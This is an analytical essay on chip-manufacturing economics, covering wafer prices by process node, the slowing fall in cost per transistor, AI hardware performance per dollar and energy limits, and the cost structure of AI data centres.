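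The cost of a transistor depends on four things:

> cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (transistors per mm² × usable area × yield)

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Suppose it costs $18,000 and holds 200 million transistors per mm². If dies covered the whole wafer and all of them worked, it would carry 14 trillion transistors at $1.27 per billion. If dies cover 90% of the wafer and 80% of them work, the cost rises to $1.77 per billion working transistors.

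### Moore's cost curve

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip company Fairchild, plotted the cost of each component against the number of components on a chip. At first, adding components made each one cheaper, because they shared one piece of silicon and one package. Beyond a certain number, the cost of each component rose again, because more complex chips had more places for a defect, so fewer of them worked.

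A simple model produces the same shape. If every component carries the same small risk of a fatal defect, the yield of a chip with *n* components is e^(−n/n₀), where n₀ depends on how clean the manufacturing is. The cost per working component is then proportional to

> 1 ÷ (n × e^(−n/n₀))

which is lowest when n = n₀. Cleaner manufacturing raises n₀, so the cheapest design becomes more complex and each component in it costs less.

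In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. A few years earlier that number had been about ten, he recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech*. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. He based the forecast on five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. People now use "Moore's law" to mean that transistors per chip double about every two years, but his original claim was about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each one.

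All the terms in the denominator improved over the following decades. In 1965 wafers were usually an inch or more across, and a 300 mm wafer has about 140 times the area of a one-inch wafer. Yields were very low in the first years of integrated circuits, and Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to raising them to 100%. But yield cannot exceed 100%, and the industry has stayed with 300 mm wafers, so only density could keep growing by large factors.

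Each new process node traditionally shrank lengths to about 0.7 times their previous size, according to lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame. This roughly halves the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit on a wafer. Even if the wafer costs 40% more, each transistor costs 30% less.

For a long time, wafer prices rose more slowly than transistor density. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* prices a 90 nm wafer at $2,000 in 2004 and a 28 nm wafer at $3,000 in 2014. If each of the three full generations after 90 nm (65, 40 and 28 nm) doubled density, the cost per transistor fell by about 80% in ten years.

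### When smaller transistors were also faster

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also ran faster without producing more heat per unit of area. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to achieve this by shrinking every dimension of the transistor and lowering its voltage by the same factor. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without this scaling, density could not have kept growing for decades, because the chips would eventually have melted.

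A transistor's power use is roughly its capacitance times the square of its voltage times the number of switches per second. When its dimensions shrink to 0.7×, its capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7×, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power use falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Its area also halves, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. The same area holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and can do about 2.8 times as much work. The cost of computing therefore fell even faster than the cost of a transistor.

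Chip companies never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. Horowitz (2014) shows that the power density of processors kept rising, partly because designers lowered voltages more slowly than Dennard prescribed. Faster logic gates were also not the only source of speed. From the mid-1980s, gates became about 100 times faster, while the performance of a single processor on real programs rose more than 3,000-fold.

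The scaling broke down around 2006, according to *Dennard scaling*, with early signs in 2004, when a Pentium 4 ran hot. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch, and lowering that minimum lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. Once voltage stops falling, a 0.7× shrink raises power per square millimetre by about 40% if clock speed is unchanged, and doubles it if clock speed rises as before. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which have been flat since 2004, according to the magazine Asterisk.

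Transistor density kept growing for another two decades, but denser chips produced more heat, which is one reason AI racks now need liquid cooling. AI chips could still use the extra transistors well, because matrix arithmetic splits easily into calculations that run at the same time. But unless chip design improved, more operations per second now required more transistors, so the cost of each transistor mattered more than before.

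### Why wafers became expensive

TSMC does not publish its prices, so all wafer prices come from leaks, analysts and the trade press. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* puts a 28 nm wafer at $5,000, well above HWCooling's price. Its figures come from Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies, who drew on a supply-chain report and his own contacts. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives about $15,000 for a 5 nm wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites supply-chain sources who put a 3 nm wafer at $25,000 to $27,000.

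| Process node | Price per wafer in HWCooling | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm (2004) | $2,000 | – |
| 28 nm (2014) | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 nm (2016) | $6,000 | – |
| 7 nm (2018) | $10,000 | – |
| 5 nm (2020) | $16,000 | about $15,000 |
| 3 nm | $18,000–20,000 | $25,000–27,000 |
| 2 nm | about $30,000 | – |

Holt attributes the increase to more complex processing, more advanced tools and more steps. Below about 28 nm, circuit lines became too fine to print in a single exposure with the ultraviolet light then in use, so manufacturers split a layer's pattern between two or more masks and repeated the coating, exposure and etching for each mask. *Paradigm Shift in Semiconductor Industry* (Or-Bach, 2014) cites a chart from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries on the extra cost of this double patterning.

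Around the same time, manufacturers switched from flat transistors to FinFETs because the flat design leaked too much current at small sizes. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate wraps around three sides of it.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength, so one exposure can replace several. But Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts the cost of a single EUV machine at about $200 million and that of a leading-edge factory at $20 billion to $30 billion. By 3 nm, some layers needed more than one exposure even with EUV, according to James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. TSMC responded with N3E, a cheaper version of the process that went back to single exposures on some layers and gave up part of the gain in density.

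TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, uses another new transistor design, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides. The next process, A16 (nominally 1.6 nm), also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. According to *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), these changes together make much of the installed equipment obsolete. At the last major transition, factories could reuse 60% to 70% of their tools.

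Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $16 billion at 5 nm and $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16. The consultant Handel Jones (2012) estimated $1 billion for 10,000 wafers a month, which is equivalent to $5 billion for 50,000. If a factory runs at full capacity and recovers its capital over five years, the capital cost per wafer is about $1,700 using Jones's figure, $5,300 at 5 nm and $9,700 at N2. Bajarin's N2 estimate is about three times what Aschenbrenner assumed per wafer of capacity when he estimated the cost of new Gigafabs.

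The formula leaves out the cost of designing a chip, which HWCooling puts at up to $725 million at 2 nm. Spread over a million chips, that is at most $725 per chip, which is a small addition to the cost of a processor that sells for tens of thousands of dollars but too much for a cheap one.

### On-chip memory stops shrinking

Density gains also became smaller because SRAM, the fast memory on every processor die that keeps data close to the circuits using it, hardly shrinks any more. Random differences between the transistors in an SRAM cell limit how low its voltage can go, as Holt explains, and those differences become harder to control as transistors get smaller.

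The SRAM cells that store data on a chip shrank from about 0.05 µm² on Intel's 14 nm process in 2016 to 0.021 µm² on TSMC's 5 nm process. On TSMC's original 3 nm process, the cells were only about 5% smaller than at 5 nm, while TSMC claimed up to 1.7 times the logic density, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that on N3E, a later version of the 3 nm process, the cells were exactly the same size as at 5 nm, although logic circuits continued to shrink.

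SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that a wafer of the original 3 nm process cost about 35% more than a 5 nm wafer. Because logic is 1.7 times as dense at 3 nm, a chip made only of logic would still cost 21% less to produce than at 5 nm. A chip that is half SRAM would shrink by only 23% and cost 4% more.

Early reports suggested that SRAM cells would start shrinking again at 2 nm. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave a cell size of about 0.0175 µm². *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus) reports that the cell was still 0.021 µm² when TSMC presented the details in 2025. TSMC had instead reduced the circuitry around the cells, which raised the density of a memory block by about 10%, to 38.1 megabits per mm². IEEE Spectrum (2025) puts the improvement at 12%. The cells already fill about 80% of the block, so removing all the other circuitry would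 raise density by only another 25%.

### Did costs stop falling at 28 nm?

McKinsey's *Moore's law* warned in 2013 that the fall in cost per transistor could level off below 28 nm. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, argued that it had already ended (Or-Bach, 2014). He wrote that rising wafer prices cancelled most of the gain from denser logic, and that memory reduced the gain further. SRAM took up more than 65% of a typical chip, and he expected it to become only about 1.1 times as dense between 28 nm and 16/14 nm, while logic could become at most four times as dense. Input, output and analogue circuits, which took up another 10% or more of the chip, would barely shrink.

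On those figures, the whole chip shrinks by only a quarter, so it costs more if the wafer price rises by more than a third.

Intel disagreed. In 2015 one of its engineers, Vivek Singh, showed a chart in which the cost per transistor fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then dropped even faster at 14 and 10 nm. In *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, Or-Bach (2015) asked which side to believe. Holt made Intel's case again in 2016, accepting that the cost of processing each square millimetre was rising faster than before but arguing that Intel had increased density even faster. Intel was describing its own factories, and its 10 nm process was not yet in mass production.

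In 2023, Milind Shah showed a chart of the cost of 100 million gates relative to 28 nm. TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* identifies him as Google's head of chip packaging. Shah concluded that the cost, which had usually fallen to 0.7× with each generation, stopped falling at 28 nm and had stayed flat since. Or-Bach reported this as confirmation of his own claim. Both men work on combining or stacking chips, which becomes more attractive if shrinking transistors no longer saves money. They may still be right, but the chart as reported includes no wafer prices, densities or yields to check.

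Apple's phone processors suggest a different answer. According to Bajarin's 2024 figures, the A7 of 2013 had 1 billion transistors and was made at 28 nm on a $5,000 wafer. The A18 Pro of 2024 had 20 billion and was made at 3 nm on an $18,000 wafer. Apple kept its dies between 80 and 125 mm² throughout. If both dies were 100 mm², the silicon for a billion transistors cost about $7.10 in the A7 and $1.27 in the A18 Pro, a 5.6-fold fall, before any losses from defects. If the dies were at opposite ends of the size range, the fall could be from 3.6-fold to almost ninefold.

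Less favourable assumptions shrink the difference a good deal. At HWCooling's $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer, the A7's transistors cost only $4.20 per billion. The A7 had about 10 million transistors per mm², but a reader of Tom's Hardware estimates that 28 nm allowed about 14 million, which would lower the cost to $3 per billion. If a 3 nm wafer costs $26,000 instead of $18,000, the A18 Pro's cost rises to $1.84 per billion. On these assumptions, the cost per transistor fell by a factor of about 1.6 in eleven years, and lower yields at 3 nm could make the fall smaller still.

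Six process generations separate 28 nm from 3 nm (20, 16, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm). If each had cut the cost per transistor by 30%, transistors would be 8.5 times cheaper. Even the favourable reading of Apple's figures shows a smaller drop, so the decline in cost slowed after 28 nm, though it probably didn't stop there, at least for phone chips. Or-Bach's forecast was too pessimistic about density, since designers could not have fitted 20 times as many transistors into the same area if most of the chip had barely shrunk.

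Most of the fall in cost per transistor since 28 nm came early. SemiAnalysis dates Apple's last big drop to 2018, when TSMC moved from 10 to 7 nm, and describes the gain at 5 nm as relatively small. The size of the 2018 drop depends on which wafer prices are used. Density rose by 69%, but HWCooling's wafer prices rose by 67%, which would have left almost no saving. For 3 nm, SemiAnalysis estimated 56% more density at 35% higher cost, or about 15% more transistors per dollar, which it called the weakest result for any major process in over 50 years.

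### What 2 nm and A16 wafers cost

N2 reached the mass market in September 2026, when Apple's first 2 nm phone chip, the A20 Pro, went on sale, according to *蘋果A20 Pro首發台積電2奈米 封裝與散熱成關鍵* (2026) from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Most reports put the price of an N2 wafer near $30,000, but they disagree about how much more that is than the price of a 3 nm wafer. TrendForce describes one account in which the increase is 50%, based on a 3 nm price of $20,000, and another in which it is 10% to 20%, based on a 3 nm price of $25,000 to $27,000.

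PhoneArena gets an N2 price of $22,000 to $24,000 by applying the smaller increase to the older 3 nm price, but the supply-chain sources for that increase put the N2 price at about $30,000.

Whether N2 makes transistors cheaper depends on which figure for the wafer price increase is correct. TSMC says that a chip on N2 is at least 1.15 times as dense as one on 3 nm. At 1.15 times the density, the cost per transistor falls only if the wafer price rises by less than about 15%. A 50% increase would make each transistor about 30% more expensive, while an increase of 10% to 20% would leave the cost within about 4% of its 3 nm level. If the smaller increase is correct, though, much of the rise in wafer prices had already happened at 3 nm.

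The evidence for wafer prices beyond 2 nm is weaker. In 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper China Times reported rumours of prices up to $45,000 per wafer for "more advanced nodes". Tom's Hardware interpreted this as referring to A16, TSMC's 1.6 nm process, in *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*. But The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028*, published in October 2026, gives the same figure for A14, the 1.4 nm process, which TSMC expects to start producing in 2028.

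If the figure does apply to A16, each transistor will cost about 36% more, because a wafer will cost 50% more and hold about 10% more transistors. According to SemiMedia, that density gain is relative to an improved version of N2, and A16 is also faster and uses less power.

Prices are also rising on processes that have not changed. TSMC plans increases of 5% to 10% from 2027, including up to 10% at 28 nm, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*, which cites Nikkei Asia. TSMC is paying more for materials, equipment and overseas factories, but it also has strong bargaining power. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) says the company now raises prices every year. A customer's cost per transistor can therefore rise even if TSMC's own cost does not.

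### Large AI chips

The cost trend is worse for AI chips than for phone chips. Bajarin's 2026 model puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI die at about $5.40 on N5, TSMC's 5 nm process, and about $11 on A16. He treats $11 as the middle of a range from the high single digits to the low teens, and is more confident that the cost is rising than he is about the exact figure. He concludes that the cost was nearly flat before it began to rise, and that smaller transistors were still cheaper, though barely, through N3E.

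Bajarin's N5 figure is more than three times what a wafer's price and peak density would suggest. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware forum calculated $1.74 per billion transistors at 5 nm and $1.29 at 3 nm, assuming that working transistors fill the entire wafer at peak density. The H100, made on a version of N5, shows why the actual cost is higher. It has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm². If a wafer yields 35 working H100s, as Aschenbrenner assumed, the good dies cover only 40% of its area. The rest is lost to defective dies and to the edges, where whole dies don't fit. The H100 also holds only about 98 million transistors per mm², compared with the 138 million that the commenter assumed. At $16,000 a wafer, its transistors cost $5.70 per billion, very close to Bajarin's figure.

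The table sets the estimates side by side.

| Estimate | What it measures | Earlier cost per billion transistors | Later cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple phone chips, at Bajarin's 2024 wafer prices | Real density, no defects | $7.10 (28 nm) | $1.27 (3 nm) |
| Tom's Hardware reader | Peak density, no defects | $1.74 (5 nm) | $1.29 (3 nm) |
| Shah | 100 million gates, relative to 28 nm | 28 nm level | flat |
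| Bajarin, large AI die | Includes losses from defects | $5.40 (5 nm) | about $11 (A16) |

Bajarin supplied both the falling Apple series and the rising AI series. They conflict less than they seem to because they mostly cover different nodes. The Apple series runs from 28 nm to 3 nm and the AI series from 5 nm to A16, so they share only the step from 5 nm to 3 nm. Most of the fall happened before that step, and most of the rise comes after it.

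The size of the rise is less certain. From N5 to A16, the reported density gains multiply to about 2 (1.56 × 1.15 × 1.10), so transistors on the two processes would cost the same if an A16 wafer cost about $31,600. If it cost $45,000 and the same share of the wafer were lost to defects, the transistor cost would rise from $5.40 to $7.70. For that cost to reach $11, the wafer would also need to have about 30% fewer working transistors than the density figures imply. Low yields on a new process could cause this shortfall, or a design with a lot of SRAM, whose density improves less with each new process.

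Bajarin's model also depends on the prices customers pay for wafers. If TSMC's margins have grown, the cost of making transistors has risen less than his figures suggest.

At $30,000 a wafer, the same calculation gives $5.60 for N2, almost unchanged from N5. The evidence for a stall between 5 and 2 nm for large AI chips is therefore stronger than the evidence for a doubling by A16. Either way, cheaper transistors cannot explain much of the recent improvement in AI hardware performance per dollar.

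### How much shrinking is left

Transistor density is still rising, but slowly. Apple's phones moved to 5 nm chips in 2020 and to 2 nm in 2026. Over those six years, the reported density gains compound to about 1.8 times, or 10% a year, compared with 41% a year when density doubled every two years. Wafer prices rose about 11% a year over the same period, by HWCooling's figures, so the wafer cost per transistor barely changed.

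Physical limits are also getting closer. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that a silicon transistor's gate cannot get much shorter than 4 to 5 nm before heat switches the transistor on and off at random. It projected that the industry would reach that length by about 2030. Gates on the 2 nm process are still longer than that, despite its name. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's international roadmap for chips, predicted that lithography would reach its limit around 2029. Researchers have built far smaller transistors from graphene and other materials, but only in the laboratory.

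After that, the roadmap turns to stacking. 3D InCites' *Trillion Transistors at IEDM* (2024) describes a planned sequence that starts with N2's transistors, which have gates on all sides. Complementary FETs (CFETs), which place one type of transistor on top of the other, come next, followed later by channels made from materials only a few atoms thick. The industry's goal of a trillion transistors, about ten times as many as in 2023, depends partly on these new transistors and partly on putting more dies into one package, which adds transistors without making any of them cheaper.

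Forecasts of the end of Moore's law have often been premature. In 1965 Moore could see about ten years ahead, and in 2016 Holt wrote that the horizon was still about ten years away. SemiAnalysis notes that many sceptics have been proved wrong, but finds that improvements in density, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl".

Stacking transistors on top of each other, in a design called a CFET, could double density without finer lines, but it adds manufacturing steps. If density doubled, transistors would get cheaper only if the wafer cost less than twice as much. To match the old 30% fall in cost per transistor each generation, the wafer could cost at most 40% more, a smaller increase than HWCooling reports for the step from 3 to 2 nm.

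## Why performance per dollar kept rising, and how long it can continue

Transistors on large AI chips cost about as much at 2 nm as they did at 5 nm, yet a dollar spent on AI chips buys far more computing than it did in 2023. In August 2026, Epoch AI used quarterly sales of 24 chips to estimate that the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025, in 2025 dollars. The trend line through the twelve quarters rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%.

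### What the estimates measure

Epoch AI calculates a chip's bit-operations per second by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ in both formats. The measure therefore excludes the usual doubling of speed when the number of bits is halved.

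Some of that gain still raises the score. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, so its score is 1.55 times as high at 4 bits. The GB300, which uses the same processor, accounted for more than half of the spending in the last quarter of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI appears to have used the GB300's 4-bit speed, because it rates the chip at roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100, and the 8-bit speed would give little more than 100 times. Using the 8-bit speed instead would lower the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year.

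The first and last quarters alone also imply about 40%. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between them, and they are 2.75 years apart:

> 2.5^(1 ÷ 2.75) ≈ 1.40

The fitted line shows faster growth than a comparison of the first and last quarters because the growth came late. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The line is therefore about 22% below the actual value in the first quarter but only 8% below it in the last. Because the period covers only one full change of chip generation, the 90% interval probably understates the uncertainty about future growth.

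Epoch AI had earlier estimated that performance per dollar grew about 30% a year for leading data-centre chips. That estimate compared chips by release date and included each chip's share of the server's cost. The newer estimate tracks the chips buyers purchased, so it jumps when they switch generations. It also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay to have them made, without a margin like Nvidia's.

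| Estimate | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average dollar spent, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Same data, first and last quarters only | 2023–2025 | 40% |
| Epoch AI, successive chip generations | since the early 2010s | about 32% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed | 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit speed | 2007–2025 | 31% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust prices for inflation; doing so would add two or three percentage points to the growth rate. Their 16-bit series also starts with chips that could only do 32-bit arithmetic, so it includes one doubling of speed from the switch to 16 bits. Without that doubling, the growth rate falls from 41% to about 36%.

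Epoch AI's figures also show that progress was uneven. The GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, a gain of 49% a year, but only about 3.6 times as much as the A100 of 2020, or 29% a year. The remaining tenfold gain came in the four years between the P100 and the A100, when Nvidia added circuits designed for matrix multiplication.

### Where the gains came from

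An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in each clock cycle. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores with the V100 in 2017. Each one did 64 of these multiply-and-add steps per cycle, enough to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third. One instruction controlled all 64 steps, so the chip used less area and energy on control. In 16-bit arithmetic, the V100 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's best chip of that year, which had no matrix circuits. AMD added them in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was slightly faster than Nvidia's at 16 bits.

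Designers can still reduce the overhead, but probably not by another factor of ten. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them are used for that arithmetic, that is about 49,000, ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier might need. Many of the others store numbers, move them around the chip or keep the calculation in order, and a processor needs them to work.

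Narrower number formats save memory and wiring, and they save transistors because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its ordinary cores with the P100, and Blackwell added 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings. A 4-bit number has at most 16 values, and only two more halvings are possible before it is a single bit. Because this source of gains is limited, measurements that mix formats can mislead. Huang's law, a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones and gives nearly double the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

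Most training does not yet use the narrowest number formats. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* suggests that 8-bit training could become standard by about 2028. Four-bit training might follow, but it is hard to keep stable. Moving from 16 bits to 4 would raise operations per dollar about fourfold, or 15% a year if the move took a decade. The benefit to the model could be smaller, because each operation would be less precise.

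The H100's single die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print at once. Blackwell chips get around this limit by joining two dies in one package. Nvidia had sold boards with two dies before, such as the K80, but a relatively slow switch connected them. Blackwell's link is fast enough for software to treat the pair as one processor.

By Nesov's figures, a Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but it has two dies, so each die is only about 1.25 times as fast. The second die roughly doubles the silicon that Nvidia has to buy. Nvidia still raised the price much less than the speed, which it could afford because the dies are a small part of the selling price. As a result, the GB200 gave 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 in late 2024. Adding more dies will help less as silicon takes up a larger share of the price.

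Nvidia has also made more room for AI arithmetic by removing circuits that AI does not need, a gain it can make only once. The 64-bit speed of its top chips, which matters mainly for scientific simulation, has fallen since the H100, and AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 in that format.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year between 2007 and 2025, despite a jump when Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with the P100 generation. Nvidia's best bandwidth then rose to 732 gigabytes per second, from 333 in the previous generation. Slow memory is one reason utilisation in training varies so widely, from 20% to 70% according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*.

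Faster links between chips also raise utilisation, which estimates based on peak speed leave out. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The index covers inference, though. Training depends less on memory bandwidth because it processes many words at once and can reuse each number it fetches.

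### The energy cost of an operation

Every operation uses electricity, which limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. They count only the chip's own 700 watts, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chip were free, the same work would be only about 11 times cheaper. Any further fall in cost would require cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

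So far, AI chips' operations per joule have risen about as fast as their performance per dollar, so a dollar of chips draws about as much power as it used to. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that efficiency doubled about every two years. Pilz and colleagues found slower growth of 34% a year for whole AI supercomputers. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B200 of 2024 at about three times the efficiency of the A100 of 2020, which is 32% a year.

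Ho and colleagues also estimated how far this could go in CMOS, the type of circuit used in nearly all digital chips. They split the energy of an operation into two parts:

> energy per operation = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires charged × voltage²)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit), and a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more to work reliably. The second part is the energy used to charge the wires that carry signals between transistors. Ho and colleagues left out leakage, the current transistors lose when they are off, because in modern transistors it is too small to affect the result much.

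They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors switched per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and drew random combinations of values. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They converted this to 16-bit arithmetic by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which puts the limit at about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the range is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

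At 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years and a 40-fold gain about 11. The limit would therefore arrive around 2038 in the central case, but it could arrive as early as 2033. Converting to 16 bits may make the limit look closer than it is, because real chips gain less from narrow formats than the square rule implies. The B300 performs about 1.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 370-fold gain.

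Manufacturers' plans would achieve little of that possible improvement. Under the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates would shrink from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037 and the voltage would fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, but the capacitance of the wires would not improve. By the formula above, those changes would make wires only about 1.7 times as efficient. Lowering the voltage to near 0.2 volts would save much more energy, but circuits run slowly at that level.

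The limit applies only to conventional chips. Reversible circuits, which recover much of the energy that ordinary ones lose as heat, could in principle exceed it. Ho and colleagues also exclude optical computing and designs that calculate inside the memory. None of these is close to replacing the GPU, so they offer little basis for a ten-year forecast.

### A 2022 forecast of the limits

*Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 Epoch AI report by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, forecast that GPU performance would stop improving between 2027 and 2035. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. They extended both trends until transistors became too small to work, somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nm, and the number of transistors per core could not fall further. The median dates for these limits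 were 2030 and 2033, and the predicted final speed was between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

The forecast covered only ordinary cores. It may still prove right for those, since the B200's ordinary cores perform about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just below the predicted range. But AI training runs on Tensor Cores, and the H100's Tensor Cores had already reached the top of that range in 2022, at 16-bit precision. The model also left out 3D designs. It used the nominal length of the process node as a stand-in for transistor size, and by that measure TSMC's 2 nm process is already in the range where shrinking was predicted to stop.

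Hobbhahn and Besiroglu converted their limit into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years, but that figure is for a whole chip and should be divided by the chip's price. At $10,000 a chip, a dollar would buy 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. In the LessWrong discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, they said they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar from the start but found prices too hard to predict.

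### The next ten years

Bit-operations per dollar will probably grow more slowly over the next decade than the 49% rate of 2023 to 2025. Between the A100 and the GB300, growth was 29% a year, or only 18% using the GB300's 8-bit speed. Those years also included gains that designers cannot keep repeating, such as adding a second die and removing 64-bit circuits. Growth of 1.2× to 1.3× a year is therefore a reasonable estimate.

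Training compute is the number of operations, whatever their bit width, so a move to narrower number formats would add to this gain. The table shows the ten-year gain with and without a move from 16-bit to 4-bit training.

| Growth in bit-operations per dollar | Ten-year gain, same format | Ten-year gain with 4-bit training | Equivalent annual rate with 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× a year | 6× | 25× | 1.38× |
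| 1.3× a year | 14× | 55× | 1.49× |
| 1.4× a year | 29× | 116× | 1.61× |
| 1.49× a year | 54× | 216× | 1.71× |

Operations per dollar could plausibly grow 1.2× to 1.5× a year. The low end assumes slow hardware progress and no change in number format, while the high end assumes hardware progress of 1.3× a year and a full move to 4 bits. A reasonable central assumption is 1.4× a year, which gives about 29 times as much computing per dollar after ten years, compared with about 54 times at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49×. The central rate is more likely to be too high than too low, because it relies on 4-bit training working at scale. Lower margins for chip suppliers could add a one-time gain.

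Energy costs could reduce these gains even before chips reach a physical limit. If hardware performance per dollar grows 1.4× a year but energy efficiency grows only 1.2×, electricity would rise from about a tenth of the combined cost of chips and power (based on Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100) to about a third in ten years. A dollar spent on both would then buy about 22 times as much computing instead of 29.

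## What an AI chip costs to make, and what cheaper fabrication would save

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Only about $0.5 billion of the upfront cost pays for the processor dies that do the arithmetic. The two largest shares, roughly $14 billion each, go to the chip designer's margin and to buildings and power equipment.

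### From the site to the servers

Epoch AI's model describes a site that a large American cloud company owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. The gigawatt includes only the power available to the computing equipment. To compare purchases with running costs, Epoch AI converts each purchase into equal yearly payments that cover wear and the cost of capital. These payments are 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings, which last longer. The total is $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for about 60% of it.

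Working backwards from those figures splits the $38 billion into about $21 billion for servers, $3 billion for networking and $14 billion for buildings, substations and cabling. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the annual total, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The annual total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

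Another Epoch AI estimate, from a survey of real sites, puts the typical capital cost somewhat higher, at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports the broker Bernstein's finer breakdown of the rest. Mechanical and electrical systems take almost a third of the budget, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for backup power supplies. Network switches take about 3% and storage at most 1.5%.

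### From the server to the silicon

The main processor in those servers is Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the HBM costs $2,900 and the advanced packaging $1,100. The logic dies, which do the computing, account for less than 15% of the production cost.

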